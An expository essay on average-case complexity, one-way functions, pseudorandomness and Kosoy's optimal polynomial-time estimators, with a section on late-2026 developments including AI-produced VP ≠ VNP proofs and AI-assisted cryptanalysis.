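The usual way to prove a problem hard is to translate instances of another hard problem into it. In the average-case theory, a correct translation isn't enough. Suppose it turns 100-bit strings into 1,000-bit strings. The results are at most a fraction 2^(−900) of all 1,000-bit strings, so an algorithm could fail on every one of them and still do very well on random inputs.

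Levin therefore added a condition called domination. If we draw a question from the first distribution and translate it, the probability of getting any particular result must be at most a polynomial times that result's probability in the second distribution. If an algorithm for the second problem fails with probability δ, then it fails on translated questions with probability at most δ times that polynomial, so an algorithm that fails rarely enough on the second problem also works for the first.

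Levin found a problem to which every NP problem with a distribution in the narrower class reduces in this way. It uses square tiles with a letter at each corner, and two tiles can lie side by side if their adjoining letters match. An instance specifies the permitted types of tile, a size n and a row of fewer than n matching tiles. The problem is to decide whether the row extends to a full n × n square. In a random instance, the row is built one tile at a time, and each permitted tile that fits the last is equally likely to come next.

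The square can record a computation, with each row showing the machine's tape at one moment. The tile types force each row to follow from the one before, so a complete square exists exactly when the machine can find a certificate for the original question.

The reduction first compresses the question to satisfy domination. In their proof for a closely related problem, Bogdanov and Trevisan give a question x of probability D(x) a codeword of at most 1 + log2(1/D(x)) bits. Coin flips produce any given codeword of m bits with probability 2^(−m), which for x's codeword is at least D(x)/2. The codeword is built from two totals, the probability of all strings before x and that same total plus D(x). If these are 0.625 and 0.6875, or 0.1010 and 0.1011 in binary, the codeword is the shared leading digits 101 with a 1 in front as a marker.

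This compression doesn't work for every samplable distribution, because the totals may be hard to calculate quickly. Impagliazzo and Levin solved this problem in 1990 by replacing the codeword with a random scrambling of x, cut to about log2(1/D(x)) bits. The right length may also be hard to calculate, but there are only polynomially many possibilities, so the reduction tries them all. It uses certificates instead of yes-or-no answers, so it can reject any certificate for a different question with the same scrambling.

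Impagliazzo and Levin showed that if all NP problems are easy on average for uniformly random inputs, they are also easy on average for every samplable distribution. A particular problem can be harder under another samplable distribution than under the uniform one, but if it is hard on average there, some NP problem must be hard on average for uniform inputs.

The theory is less useful for understanding a particular natural problem. Levin and Venkatesan found a graph-colouring problem that is as hard on average as any in NP. But Bogdanov and Trevisan report no such result for random instances of 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem in logic, even at the settings where researchers believe it is hard.

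### One-way functions and five possible worlds

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. If someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), every fast algorithm has a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Multiplying two large random primes is the standard candidate. One-way functions let someone create a hard problem while already knowing its answer, which is what cryptography needs.

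Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds, all consistent with what had been proved at the time. In each, a schoolteacher called Professor Grouse tries to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that Grouse can answer but Gauss can't.

In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something nearly as strong holds, so Gauss can solve any problem whose solution Grouse can check. A fast predictor would hardly need probabilities for theorems with reasonably short proofs, because it could find the proofs. For uncertain events, it could estimate probabilities by approximately counting the possible sequences of events, even if there were exponentially many.

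In Heuristica, NP problems have hard instances, but they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day. A fast predictor would be right about nearly all questions from any samplable source. Mathematical problems might still be hard, because solving one often suggests the next. Suppose a problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up. If the first takes time T to think up, it takes 2T to solve. The second then takes 3T to think up, including the time spent on the first, and 6T to solve. The total time triples with every problem, reaching about 3.5 billion times T after 20 problems.

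In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on average but there are no one-way functions. Grouse can set Gauss problems that neither of them can solve. If Grouse generates a problem and its answer together from random bits, Gauss can find bits that would produce the same problem and use them to get an answer. A fast predictor could learn to imitate an unknown program from examples of its inputs and outputs, if the inputs came from a samplable distribution, but the predictor would have no fast source of solved examples for the hard problems.

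In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so Grouse can pick x, compute f(x) and ask Gauss to find an input that gives this output. Grouse can also ask yes-or-no questions whose answers he knows but on which no fast predictor does noticeably better than always assigning probability 1/2. One-way functions can also be used to build pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that fast tests can't distinguish from a random string.

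In Cryptomania, public-key cryptography is possible too. Grouse and a favourite student can agree on a secret while Gauss listens, and even the full transcript of their conversation gives a fast predictor no useful help in guessing it. Impagliazzo thought this world was closest to ours, but warned that confidence in it rested on the lack of any known good method of attack.

### Why a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough

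If one-way functions exist, then some NP problems are hard on average, which in turn implies that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse of either implication, so a proof that P ≠ NP might not rule out Heuristica or Pessiland.

For some problems, hardness in the worst case implies hardness on typical inputs. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column, which is the determinant without the minus signs. Suppose a program computes permanents modulo a large prime and is wrong on fewer than one in 3(n + 1) matrices. To find the permanent of a particular matrix A, we pick a random matrix B and run the program on A + B, A + 2B and so on up to A + (n + 1)B. Each of these is uniformly random, so all the answers are right with probability at least 2/3. The permanent of A + tB is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 correct values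 determine it, and setting t = 0 gives the permanent of A. Therefore, if the permanent is hard to compute in the worst case, it is also hard to compute on a noticeable share of all matrices.

Similar methods work for PSPACE, but there are strong reasons to doubt that they work for NP. Reductions like this one choose all their queries in advance, and the distribution of each query doesn't depend on the input. In 1993, Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed that such a reduction for an NP-complete problem would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times, such as whether a circuit is the smallest that computes its function. If it collapsed, alternations beyond some fixed number would add no power, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. In 2003, Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to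 queries with any distribution, as long as the reduction chooses them in advance and works with any solver, however built.

This leaves open reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers, or that inspect the solver's code. There are also exceptions among problems not known to be NP-complete. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai constructed random problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, that are as hard as the worst cases of a related lattice problem.

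In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then algorithms can solve all of them on every input in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. This bound is far above polynomial time, but for n = 1,000 and a constant of 1 it is about 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1000 for trying every string of n bits.

*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies two tasks about the shortest program that prints a string within t steps, where programs may use random bits and get free answers to questions in the hierarchy. The coarse task is to distinguish strings that have a short program of this kind from strings that have none even when the time limit is raised to a large power of t. It is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average. The fine task raises the limit only to t plus a polynomial in n, and it is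 easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on every input. Ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy therefore amounts to showing that a fast algorithm for the coarse task would yield one for the fine task.

Their proof also suggests that the hard inputs in such a world would have short programs that take a very long time to produce them, which fits Grouse's week-long search. If the hierarchy is easy on average, the time needed for an input x is roughly 2^d, where d is the difference in length between the shortest fast program that outputs x and the shortest program of any speed that does. For most strings of length n, d is at most about log n, because no program is much shorter than the string itself.

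Goldberg and colleagues prove that the gap cannot be closed by any argument that would still hold if every algorithm could consult the same imaginary subroutine, called an oracle. Many standard proofs in complexity theory use such arguments.

### Where the foundations stood in December 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The proofs show that circuits that only add and multiply can't compute the permanents of n × n matrices with polynomially many operations, although they can compute determinants that way. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on circuit size as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) and OpenAI's as exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), while the best known circuits have size about 2^n. If the hidden constant is 1, Anthropic's bound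 doesn't reach n^10 until n has 435 digits, but it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that P versus NP was still open on 3 December and that nobody knows whether the new result will help resolve it. The existence of one-way functions would imply P ≠ NP, so it was also unproved.

AI systems have weakened some cryptographic schemes built on problems that people hoped were hard. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that in July an Anthropic model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Using the symmetry cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million, and the designers withdrew the scheme from the US standards process.

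In late November, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers. The company actually announced an attack on an encryption method that is not widely used. The attack would need a quantum computer with more qubits than there are atoms in the known universe. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat but thinks the result is too important to dismiss.

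Neither attack shows that one-way functions don't exist, because other candidates remain. But Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is, so a fast algorithm for inverting it would show that none exist, ruling out both Minicrypt and Cryptomania.

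## When does a fully determined answer look random to a fast observer?

If a one-way function never gives two inputs the same output, its output determines the input completely, and still no fast algorithm can find that input. In the early 1980s, cryptographers built a general theory of randomness for observers with limited time on facts of this kind. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali needed a definition of a secure cipher, and required that no fast algorithm could tell the encryptions of two messages apart. In general, two families of distributions X_k and Y_k are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time test D, the difference

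|Pr[D(X_k) = 1] − Pr[D(Y_k) = 1]|

is negligible in k. The test reads one sample and outputs 1 ("accept") or 0, and the difference is its advantage.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast deterministic algorithm that turns a short random seed into a longer output computationally indistinguishable from coin flips. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali built one in 1982 from a number-theoretic problem believed to be hard. Andrew Yao's definition, from the same year, requires the output to pass every fast test.

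Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. It has at most 2^128 possible outputs, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, so an observer with enough time could recognise them by trying every seed. At a trillion seeds a second, this would take about 10^19 years.

Suppose two people see the first 999,999 bits of an output and have to give the probability that the last bit is a 1. One has 10^19 years to answer and should say 0 or 1 if only one seed fits the bits so far. The other has one second and should say 1/2. Both have seen the same bits and know the same generator, so they have the same information in the usual sense. Their answers differ because the probability depends on the observer's computing time as well as on the string.

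### Why an unpredictable next bit is enough

Blum and Micali required only that no fast algorithm could guess the next bit of an output from the earlier bits with a non-negligible advantage over a coin flip. Yao proved that this requirement is equivalent to passing every fast test.

One direction is easy. If an algorithm guesses the ith bit correctly with probability 1/2 + a, we can turn it into a test that accepts when the guess is right. This test accepts outputs with probability 1/2 + a and coin flips with probability 1/2, so its advantage is a.

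The other direction uses the hybrid argument. Suppose a test D accepts n-bit outputs with a probability higher by ε than for coin flips. Let H_i be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits are coin flips, and let p_i be the probability that D accepts it. H_0 is all coin flips and H_n is a real output, so

(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_n − p_(n−1)) = ε.

At least one of these n steps must be ε/n or more. At that step, H_(i−1) and H_i differ only in the ith bit, which is a coin flip in one and the generator's bit in the other.

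To predict the ith bit, take the first i − 1 bits of the output, flip a coin b for the ith and more coins for the rest, and run D. If D accepts, guess b. If it rejects, guess the opposite. Let u be the probability that D accepts when b is the true bit, and v the probability when it isn't. The guess is right with probability (u + 1 − v)/2. Since u = p_i and (u + v)/2 = p_(i−1), this comes to

1/2 + (p_i − p_(i−1)) ≥ 1/2 + ε/n.

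A test with an advantage of 1% on 1,000-bit outputs therefore yields a predictor that is right at least 50.001% of the time. The advantage shrinks by at most a factor of n, the output length, so a non-negligible advantage stays non-negligible.

The definition in terms of tests doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so a generator whose bits are unpredictable from left to right is also unpredictable from right to left. This is hard to see by thinking only about prediction.

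### The Goldreich–Levin theorem

A one-way function f may still reveal much of its input x. For example, it might scramble the first half of x and copy the second half. A hard-core predicate is a single bit, computed from x, that no fast algorithm can guess from f(x) with more than a negligible advantage. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed how to construct one from any one-way function.

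The observer sees f(x) and a random string r as long as x, and must guess the inner product ⟨x, r⟩. This bit is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s at the positions where r has a 1. For x = 1011 and r = 0110, the relevant bits of x are 0 and 1, so the inner product is 1.

The proof turns any good guesser B into an algorithm that inverts f. Suppose x has 100 bits.

If B is always right, let r have a 1 only at position i. The inner product is then the ith bit of x, so 100 questions reveal x.

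B could be right for 90% of the strings r and still be wrong on all 100 of those questions. Instead, we can pick r at random and ask B about r and about r with its ith bit flipped. The two inner products differ exactly when the ith bit of x is 1. Each question on its own is uniformly random, so both answers are right at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of r recovers the bit.

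If B is right for only 51% of the strings, up to 98% of such pairs could contain a mistake. The solution is to use B for only one of the two answers and guess the other. Hundreds of thousands of separate guesses would almost certainly not all be right, but we can guess the inner products of x with just 19 random strings and compute the rest. One of the 2^19 = 524,288 possible sets of guesses is right. Because ⟨x, r⟩ XOR ⟨x, s⟩ = ⟨x, r XOR s⟩, that set gives the inner products of x with all 524,287 strings obtained by XORing one or more of the 19.

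For each of these strings, we flip the ith bit, run B on the result, and compare its output with the known inner product. This gives one vote on the ith bit of x. Each vote is right 51% of the time and any two votes are independent, so by Chebyshev's inequality the majority is wrong with probability below 0.5%. All 100 bits are therefore right at once more than half the time. We don't know which of the 524,288 guesses is right, but we can try them all and check each resulting candidate for x by computing f. The inputs to B don't depend on the guess, so about 52 million runs of B are enough.

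Even if B's advantage is only an average over x, B must have at least half that advantage on a noticeable share of inputs. A fast B would therefore invert f too often for f to be one-way.

If f is one-to-one, f(x) and r fully determine the inner product, but 1/2 is still the best fast forecast. Kosoy uses this kind of example to show that a constant 1/2 can be an optimal estimator. The argument needs only a one-way function, which much of cryptography already assumes. For the digits of pi, the only argument for 1/2 was that nobody had found a shortcut to those particular digits.

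If f also maps the n-bit strings onto themselves, it gives a generator that outputs ⟨x, r⟩, replaces x with f(x), and repeats. Someone who has the later bits, or even the later values of x, can't guess an earlier bit, by the Goldreich–Levin theorem. So the output is unpredictable from right to left, and by Yao's equivalence it passes every fast test. A 1999 paper by Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby gives a more complicated construction that works with any one-way function.

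### How uncertainty adds up

Suppose the best fast algorithm guesses the answer to a random yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time. How well can it guess the XOR of the answers to ten such questions, drawn independently? If it has to guess each answer separately, it gets the XOR right with probability

1/2 + (2 × 0.75 − 1)^10 / 2 ≈ 0.5005,

or about 50.05%. The same rule gave the forecast of 4/9 for the XOR of two bits in Garrabrant's counterexample to Solomonoff-style prediction.

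But a fast algorithm receives all ten questions together and might find a pattern in the whole list. Yao's XOR lemma limits how much this can help. It concerns circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, with a separate network for each input size. Suppose no circuit of s gates answers more than a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of n-bit questions correctly. Then for every ε above 0, no circuit of about s × (ε/n)^c gates, where c is a constant, guesses the XOR of k independent answers with probability above

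1/2 + (δ^k + ε)/2.

The extra term ε comes from allowing arbitrary strategies. With δ = 0.5 and k = 10, δ^k is about 0.001, so an ε of 0.0001 hardly matters. With k = 100, δ^k is about 8 × 10^(−31). To match that, ε would have to be so small that the lemma would cover only circuits about (10^30 × n)^c times smaller than the original ones. When the original questions are hard for all polynomial-size circuits, taking k = n makes the advantage negligible, but the lemma doesn't prove that it is exponentially small.

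This may not be just a weakness of the proof. In 2012 Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues studied the related task of inverting many copies of a one-way function at once. Under an unusual assumption about hash functions, they built examples in which the chance of success never falls below a chosen negligible amount, no matter how many copies there are.

A success rate of 75% can also arise because half the questions are easy and the other half can only be guessed. The XOR is then computable only when all ten questions are easy, which happens once in 1,024 times, so the success rate is again about 50.05%. Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that any problem that is moderately hard on average for circuits has a sizeable set of inputs on which smaller circuits do hardly better than a coin flip. Thomas Holenstein later raised the guaranteed size of this set to about twice the error rate, or half the inputs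 in this example.

### Three tests for a single sequence

Computational indistinguishability applies to distributions. It can't show that a single string looks random, because a test could have that string built in and accept only it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, so it makes sense to call the others random. By this standard, though, no long sequence of computable answers is random. A very short program prints the first billion digits of pi, whether or not anyone can guess a digit quickly.

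The generator's million bits still have a short description when the program must run fast, because a short, fast program produces them from a 128-bit seed. But a fast observer can't find the seed. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if time-limited Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard to compute on average.

In the early 1990s Jack Lutz worked with polynomial-time randomness, the betting standard that pi and Champernowne's number both fail. The function d that gives a gambler's capital after each string w of outcomes is a martingale, meaning that the bets are fair:

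d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1))/2.

Some computable sequences meet this standard, and the proof needs no unproved assumptions. The construction lists the polynomial-time gamblers and gives the jth a fraction 2^(−j) of a fund. At every step, it chooses the next bit so that the fund's total value doesn't rise. Such a bit always exists because the bets are fair. The total never exceeds its starting value, so the jth gambler never has more than 2^j times its initial capital. To save time, the construction brings in the gamblers gradually, which doesn't affect the argument. Simulating more and more gamblers takes slightly more than polynomial time, so the sequence is fully determined but takes slightly too long for the gamblers to compute. A cryptographic generator is much harder to construct, because its output must pass tests that are allowed more time than the generator.

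Lutz used these gamblers to measure the size of complexity classes. A class counts as small if one fast gambler can win on every problem in it. Lutz proposed as a working hypothesis that NP is not small in this sense, which would imply P ≠ NP.

Irreducible patterns, which Garrabrant and colleagues defined for the Benford test, differ from both. The tests in their definition only select sentences, and they can use an earlier answer only if they can compute it in time. Suppose coin flips decide the odd-numbered sentences, and each even-numbered sentence has the same answer as the one before it. A gambler who learns each answer before the next bet can win every bet on an even-numbered sentence. A program that selects sentences by number alone can't exploit the repetition, because the frequency of true sentences among its selections still tends to 1/2 at almost the usual rate. So this sequence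 is almost surely an irreducible pattern, although it isn't random for polynomial-time gamblers.

Some implications do hold in the other direction. If every initial segment of an infinite sequence is incompressible to within a constant (for programs that mark their own end), then no computable gambler wins on it. If no polynomial-time gambler wins on a sequence, then the fraction of 1s approaches one half in every infinite subsequence that a polynomial-time rule selects, because otherwise a gambler could win by betting only on the selected bits. The definition of an irreducible pattern also requires a particular rate of convergence, with one constant for all tests. A gambler with enough extra time to run all the testing programs could win on any sequence that violates this requirement, by dividing the starting capital among the programs and giving longer ones less.

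The weaker standard seems right for mathematical questions whose answers come long after the forecasts, because the gambler's winnings on the repeated sentences depend on answers a real forecaster wouldn't have yet.

### From hard problems to random-looking strings

In 1988 Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed how to turn any function that is hard enough on average into a pseudorandom generator. Suppose f gives a yes-or-no answer for each 101-bit input. The seed is 10,201 random bits arranged in a square of 101 columns and 101 rows. Each polynomial of degree at most 2, taken modulo 101, picks one bit from every column, and applying f to those 101 bits gives one output bit. There are 101^3 = 1,030,301 such polynomials, so the generator produces that many output bits. Two different polynomials agree in at most two columns, so any two output bits share at most two seed bits.

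If a test could distinguish the outputs from coin flips, the hybrid argument would give a predictor that guesses some output bit from the earlier ones. We can then fix the seed bits that this output bit doesn't use, choosing the values that help the predictor most. Each earlier output bit now depends on at most two bits of the input to f, so a table with four entries can replace it. The predictor and about a million of these small tables form a circuit that guesses f better than chance. So if no circuit of that size can guess f better than chance, no such test exists.

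In 1997 Impagliazzo and Wigderson used a version of this construction with a more efficient form of the XOR lemma. They proved that if some problem solvable in time 2^(O(n)) needs circuits of size 2^(Ω(n)), then every yes-or-no problem with a fast randomized algorithm also has a fast deterministic one.

Nobody has proved that such a problem exists. The best lower bound on circuit size for a function in P is about 3.5n gates, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026). Even for problems solvable in exponential time with instant answers to NP questions, the first bound that grows faster than linearly came only in 2026. It is about n√(log n) and follows from a faster 3SAT algorithm that OpenAI found.

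The proofs of VP ≠ VNP give a hard function, but only for circuits that add and multiply. In 2004, Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo had worked out how to use such a function for polynomial identity testing, which asks whether an arithmetic circuit computes the zero polynomial, as (x + y)(x − y) − x² + y² does. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that randomness makes this easy. If we choose each variable at random from a million values, a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 evaluates to zero with probability at most one in 10,000. Chukhin and colleagues report that the best known deterministic algorithms for general circuits take exponential time.

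Kabanets and Impagliazzo used the permanent as f. They replaced each variable of the circuit with the permanent of a small matrix, whose entries come from a much smaller shared set of variables. If this turned a nonzero polynomial into zero, one could build a small circuit for the permanent. So if the permanent is hard, it is enough to check the points that these few variables can produce.

Anthropic's lower bound for m × m permanents, exp(Ω((log m)^(4/3))), is large enough to use here. For a circuit of size n whose polynomial has degree at most polynomial in n, the matrices need about exp(O((log n)^(3/4))) rows, and checking all the points takes time

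exp(exp(O((log n)^(3/4)))).

This running time is less than 2^(n^a) for every a above 0, but far more than polynomial. If every hidden constant were 1, a circuit of a million gates would take about e^1,300 steps. A lower bound of the form 2^(m^a) would have given a much faster test that runs in time 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n.

The resulting points look random only to tests of whether a polynomial is zero. The VP ≠ VNP proofs don't yet yield a generator whose output looks random to fast tests in general, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Computational Complexity notes that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even its natural Boolean counterpart, which is weaker than showing that NP lacks polynomial-size circuits.

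A theorem by Chukhin and colleagues had offered another possible route. It shows that either some problem in NE (the version of NP with time 2^(O(n))) needs circuits of nearly the maximum size, or a form of VP ≠ VNP holds for circuits that use only the constants 1 and −1. The second alternative follows from VP ≠ VNP over any single field. Aaronson reports that the new proofs cover every field in which 1 + 1 isn't 0, so the second alternative is true and the theorem no longer implies anything about NE.

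Pseudorandomness can make Boolean lower bounds harder to prove. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1994 that many proof methods, if they worked, would yield an efficient test that distinguishes pseudorandom functions from random ones. Aaronson expects that the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid this kind of obstacle because they end with diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from everything on a list.

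### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

Claude Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of information, doesn't account for computing time. The generator's million bits have an entropy of at most 128 bits, because the 128-bit seed determines them all. A distribution has high pseudoentropy if no fast observer can distinguish it from one with high entropy, so the same output has a pseudoentropy of a million bits. In *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025), Lunjia Hu and Salil Vadhan relate several versions of pseudoentropy to how hard the data are to predict.

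A high figure doesn't show whether there is anything to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues, 2026) splits the information in data into two parts. It considers all programs that can calculate probabilities for the data and draw samples within a given time limit. It then selects the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and the expected number of bits is the time-bounded entropy.

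For a fast observer, the generator's output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best short program assigns probability 1/2 to each bit. The first million digits of Champernowne's number have almost none of either. Data have high epiplexity only if a long program predicts them so much better than a short one that it saves more bits in encoding the data than its extra length adds.

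The number of bits a fast predictor needs also depends on the order of the data. Let f be a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings onto themselves, and pick x at random. Encoding x first takes n bits, and f(x) then takes no more because it is easy to compute from x. Encoding f(x) first also takes n bits, but x then takes more than any fixed multiple of log n additional bits. If it took fewer, the predictor would often give x a probability of at least one over some polynomial in n, and sampling from the predictor would invert f. In Shannon's theory, the total is n bits in either order.

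Finding the exact epiplexity of real data requires proving that no other program within the time limit does better, which is usually infeasible. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate it from the training of neural networks, for example from the area between a network's prediction loss curve and its final loss. The estimate depends on the network and how it was trained, so a low value may mean only that this network failed to learn the structure.

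## What is the best probability estimate that polynomial time allows?

Probability theory defines the best guess for someone who knows only some of the facts. Kosoy's definition of an optimal estimator has the same form, but it limits the guesser's computing time instead of their information.

### The best guess from partial information

Suppose someone draws a question x from a known distribution and shows a guesser only m(x), which is part of the information in x. The guesser must forecast f(x), which could be a yes-or-no answer (1 or 0) or any other number. The best forecast is the conditional expectation, the average value of f over all the questions that fit what the guesser has seen.

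For example, let x be a random whole number from 1 to 100, let m(x) be its last digit, and let f(x) be 1 if x is prime and 0 otherwise. Seven of the ten numbers ending in 3 are prime, so the best forecast after a 3 is 0.7. It is 0.6 after a 7, 0.5 after a 1 or a 9, 0.1 after a 2 or a 5, and 0 after any other digit. These forecasts have an average squared error of 0.113. Always forecasting 0.25, the overall share of primes, gives an average squared error of 0.1875.

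No other rule based on the last digit does better. The earlier formula for the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast extends to any random quantity Y, as *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) proves. If Y has mean μ and the forecast is q, then

E[(q − Y)²] = (q − μ)² + Var(Y),

where E stands for the average. The best choice is again q = μ, and applying this to each last digit in turn gives the forecasts above.

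Kosoy chose squared error as the only scoring rule that is proper for expected values of every kind, which isn't quite right. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reviews a 1971 result by Savage that identifies the whole family of such rules. Each one comes from a convex function φ and has the form

φ(Y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(Y − q).

Squared error comes from φ(Y) = Y². For positive quantities, φ(Y) = −ln Y gives Y/q − ln(Y/q) − 1, which also has its lowest average when q is the mean. Statisticians call these rules Bregman divergences, and *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) considers only these for forecasts of a mean. Up to a constant factor, squared error is the only Bregman divergence that depends only on the difference between forecast and outcome. It also lets us treat forecasts as points in space and errors as distances, which most of Kosoy's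 proofs use.

### From partial information to limited time

The conditional expectation has the lowest average squared error of all rules that depend only on m(x). Kosoy replaces "depend only on m(x)" with "run in polynomial time". The guesser now sees the whole question x but has limited time to compute with it.

A problem consists of a distribution over strings for each size k, together with a bounded function f to estimate. Let P be an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in k and whose outputs are bounded. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every rival Q that also runs in polynomial time,

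E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) is an error that shrinks as k grows and may depend on Q. The averages are over random questions of size k and over any coin flips the algorithms make.

An optimal estimator P can have a large average squared error at every size, as long as no other polynomial-time estimator has a much smaller one. Kosoy calls an estimator "perfect" if its average squared error does become small as the size grows. Perfect estimators are closely related to the heuristic algorithms in average-case complexity.

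This definition is still demanding because polynomial time has no largest exponent. An estimator that takes k³ steps must eventually do about as well as any that takes k^100. The next section discusses whether such an estimator exists for a given problem.

### How small an error, and how much help

The definition has two adjustable parts. The first is how small ε(k) must be. We could require it to be negligible, or only to be at most a constant times 1/k. Kosoy requires the sum of two acceptable errors to be acceptable, so that a proof can combine several comparisons. Any error smaller than an acceptable one must also be acceptable, and so must some exponentially small error, because algorithms have to round their numbers. The second adjustable part is the time available, which can be given its own parameter so that an estimator may improve when it gets more time for questions of the same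 size.

The second part is how many coin flips and how much advice the algorithms may use. The advice can be empty, or its length can be constant, logarithmic or polynomial in k. Kosoy's framework was earlier called "optimal predictor schemes", and the forum post *predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* develops the logarithmic case.

Advice is at least as useful as an equal number of coin flips. If an algorithm flips 20 coins, its average error is the mean over about a million sequences, so at least one sequence gives an error no larger than the average. For each input size, 20 bits of advice can store that sequence. An estimator that is optimal compared with algorithms that use advice is therefore also optimal compared with algorithms that use as many coin flips instead.

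Allowing more advice weakens the definition by adding candidates for P, including some that no program could find, but also strengthens it by requiring P to be optimal against estimators that use the extra advice. The best results give an estimator that uses little or no advice and is optimal against estimators that use a lot.

### A bit for which 1/2 is the best answer

Kosoy's basic example uses the hard-core bit from the Goldreich–Levin theorem. It starts with a one-to-one one-way function f. The questioner picks random k-bit strings x and r, reveals r and f(x), and asks for b, the inner product of x and r.

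The estimator that always says 1/2 has an average squared error of exactly 1/4. By Theorem 2.3, it is optimal, with a negligible ε.

To prove this, suppose that some fast rival Q has an average squared error of at most 1/4 − d. We can assume that Q's outputs lie between 0 and 1, since moving any others to the nearer end of that range only reduces the error. We turn Q into a guesser by running it and then answering 1 with probability equal to its output. (Fair coin flips can match that probability to within 2^(−k), which is too little to matter.)

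On a question where Q says q, this guesser is wrong with probability |q − b|. The average of |q − b| is at most the square root of the average of (q − b)², so the guesser is wrong with probability at most

√(1/4 − d) ≤ 1/2 − d.

A rival with an error of 0.2499 would therefore give a guesser that is right at least 50.01% of the time. If d were more than negligible, the guesser would contradict the Goldreich–Levin theorem, so no fast rival can improve on 1/4 by more than a negligible amount. If f is hard to invert even with polynomial advice, then the estimate 1/2 is also optimal against rivals with polynomial advice.

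The answer 1/2 depends on the questioner revealing f(x) rather than x. Given x, a fast algorithm can compute b with error 0. We can easily turn this easy question into the hard one by applying f to x, which preserves both the answer and the distribution. This would be a valid reduction in ordinary average-case complexity. But if we use it to apply the hard question's estimator to the easy question, we get a forecast of 1/2 even though a fast algorithm can compute the answer.

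Kosoy therefore also requires a reduction to have a fast algorithm that takes a translated question and draws a random original question that leads to it. Here that would mean recovering x from f(x), which nobody can do quickly.

### Errors that no fast test can exploit

In the prime-number example, the forecast for numbers ending in 3 is 0.7. This is too low by 0.3 for each of the seven primes and too high by 0.7 for each of the three composites, so the errors add up to zero. They also add up to zero for every other last digit. If we multiply each error by any quantity that depends only on the last digit, the average of the products is still zero.

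Kosoy's orthogonality condition is the computational version of this. It requires that, for every fast test S with bounded outputs,

|E[(P − f) × S]| ≤ ε(k).

S can use the question and P's output. The fast algorithms resemble a plane, f is a point outside it, and P is the nearest point in the plane, so the line from f to P must be perpendicular to the plane. The algorithms don't form an exact plane, so the two conditions have to allow for small errors.

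We can also read the condition as a statement about bets. Suppose a ticket costs P(x) and pays f(x), and a bettor buys S(x) tickets, or sells them if S(x) is negative. The bettor's average profit is E[(f − P) × S]. The condition holds if no fast bettor with bounded stakes can make an average profit, or loss, of more than ε(k). The condition is closely related to multicalibration, and a later section compares the two.

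By Theorem 2.2, an estimator that meets the orthogonality condition is optimal. For any rival Q,

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)].

The middle term on the right can't be negative. Since P and Q are both fast, Q − P is an allowed test, so the last term is at most 2ε(k) in size. Q can therefore beat P by at most 2ε(k).

Theorem 2.1 gives the converse, with a loss. Suppose P is optimal but some test S, with outputs between −1 and 1, has E[(P − f) × S] = c, where c is positive. We can then build a rival by subtracting a small multiple of S from P. The average squared error of P − tS is at most

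E[(P − f)²] − 2tc + t².

With t = c, the rival's error is lower than P's by at least c². Because P is optimal, this improvement is at most ε(k), so c is at most √ε(k). If c is negative, adding the multiple of S works the same way.

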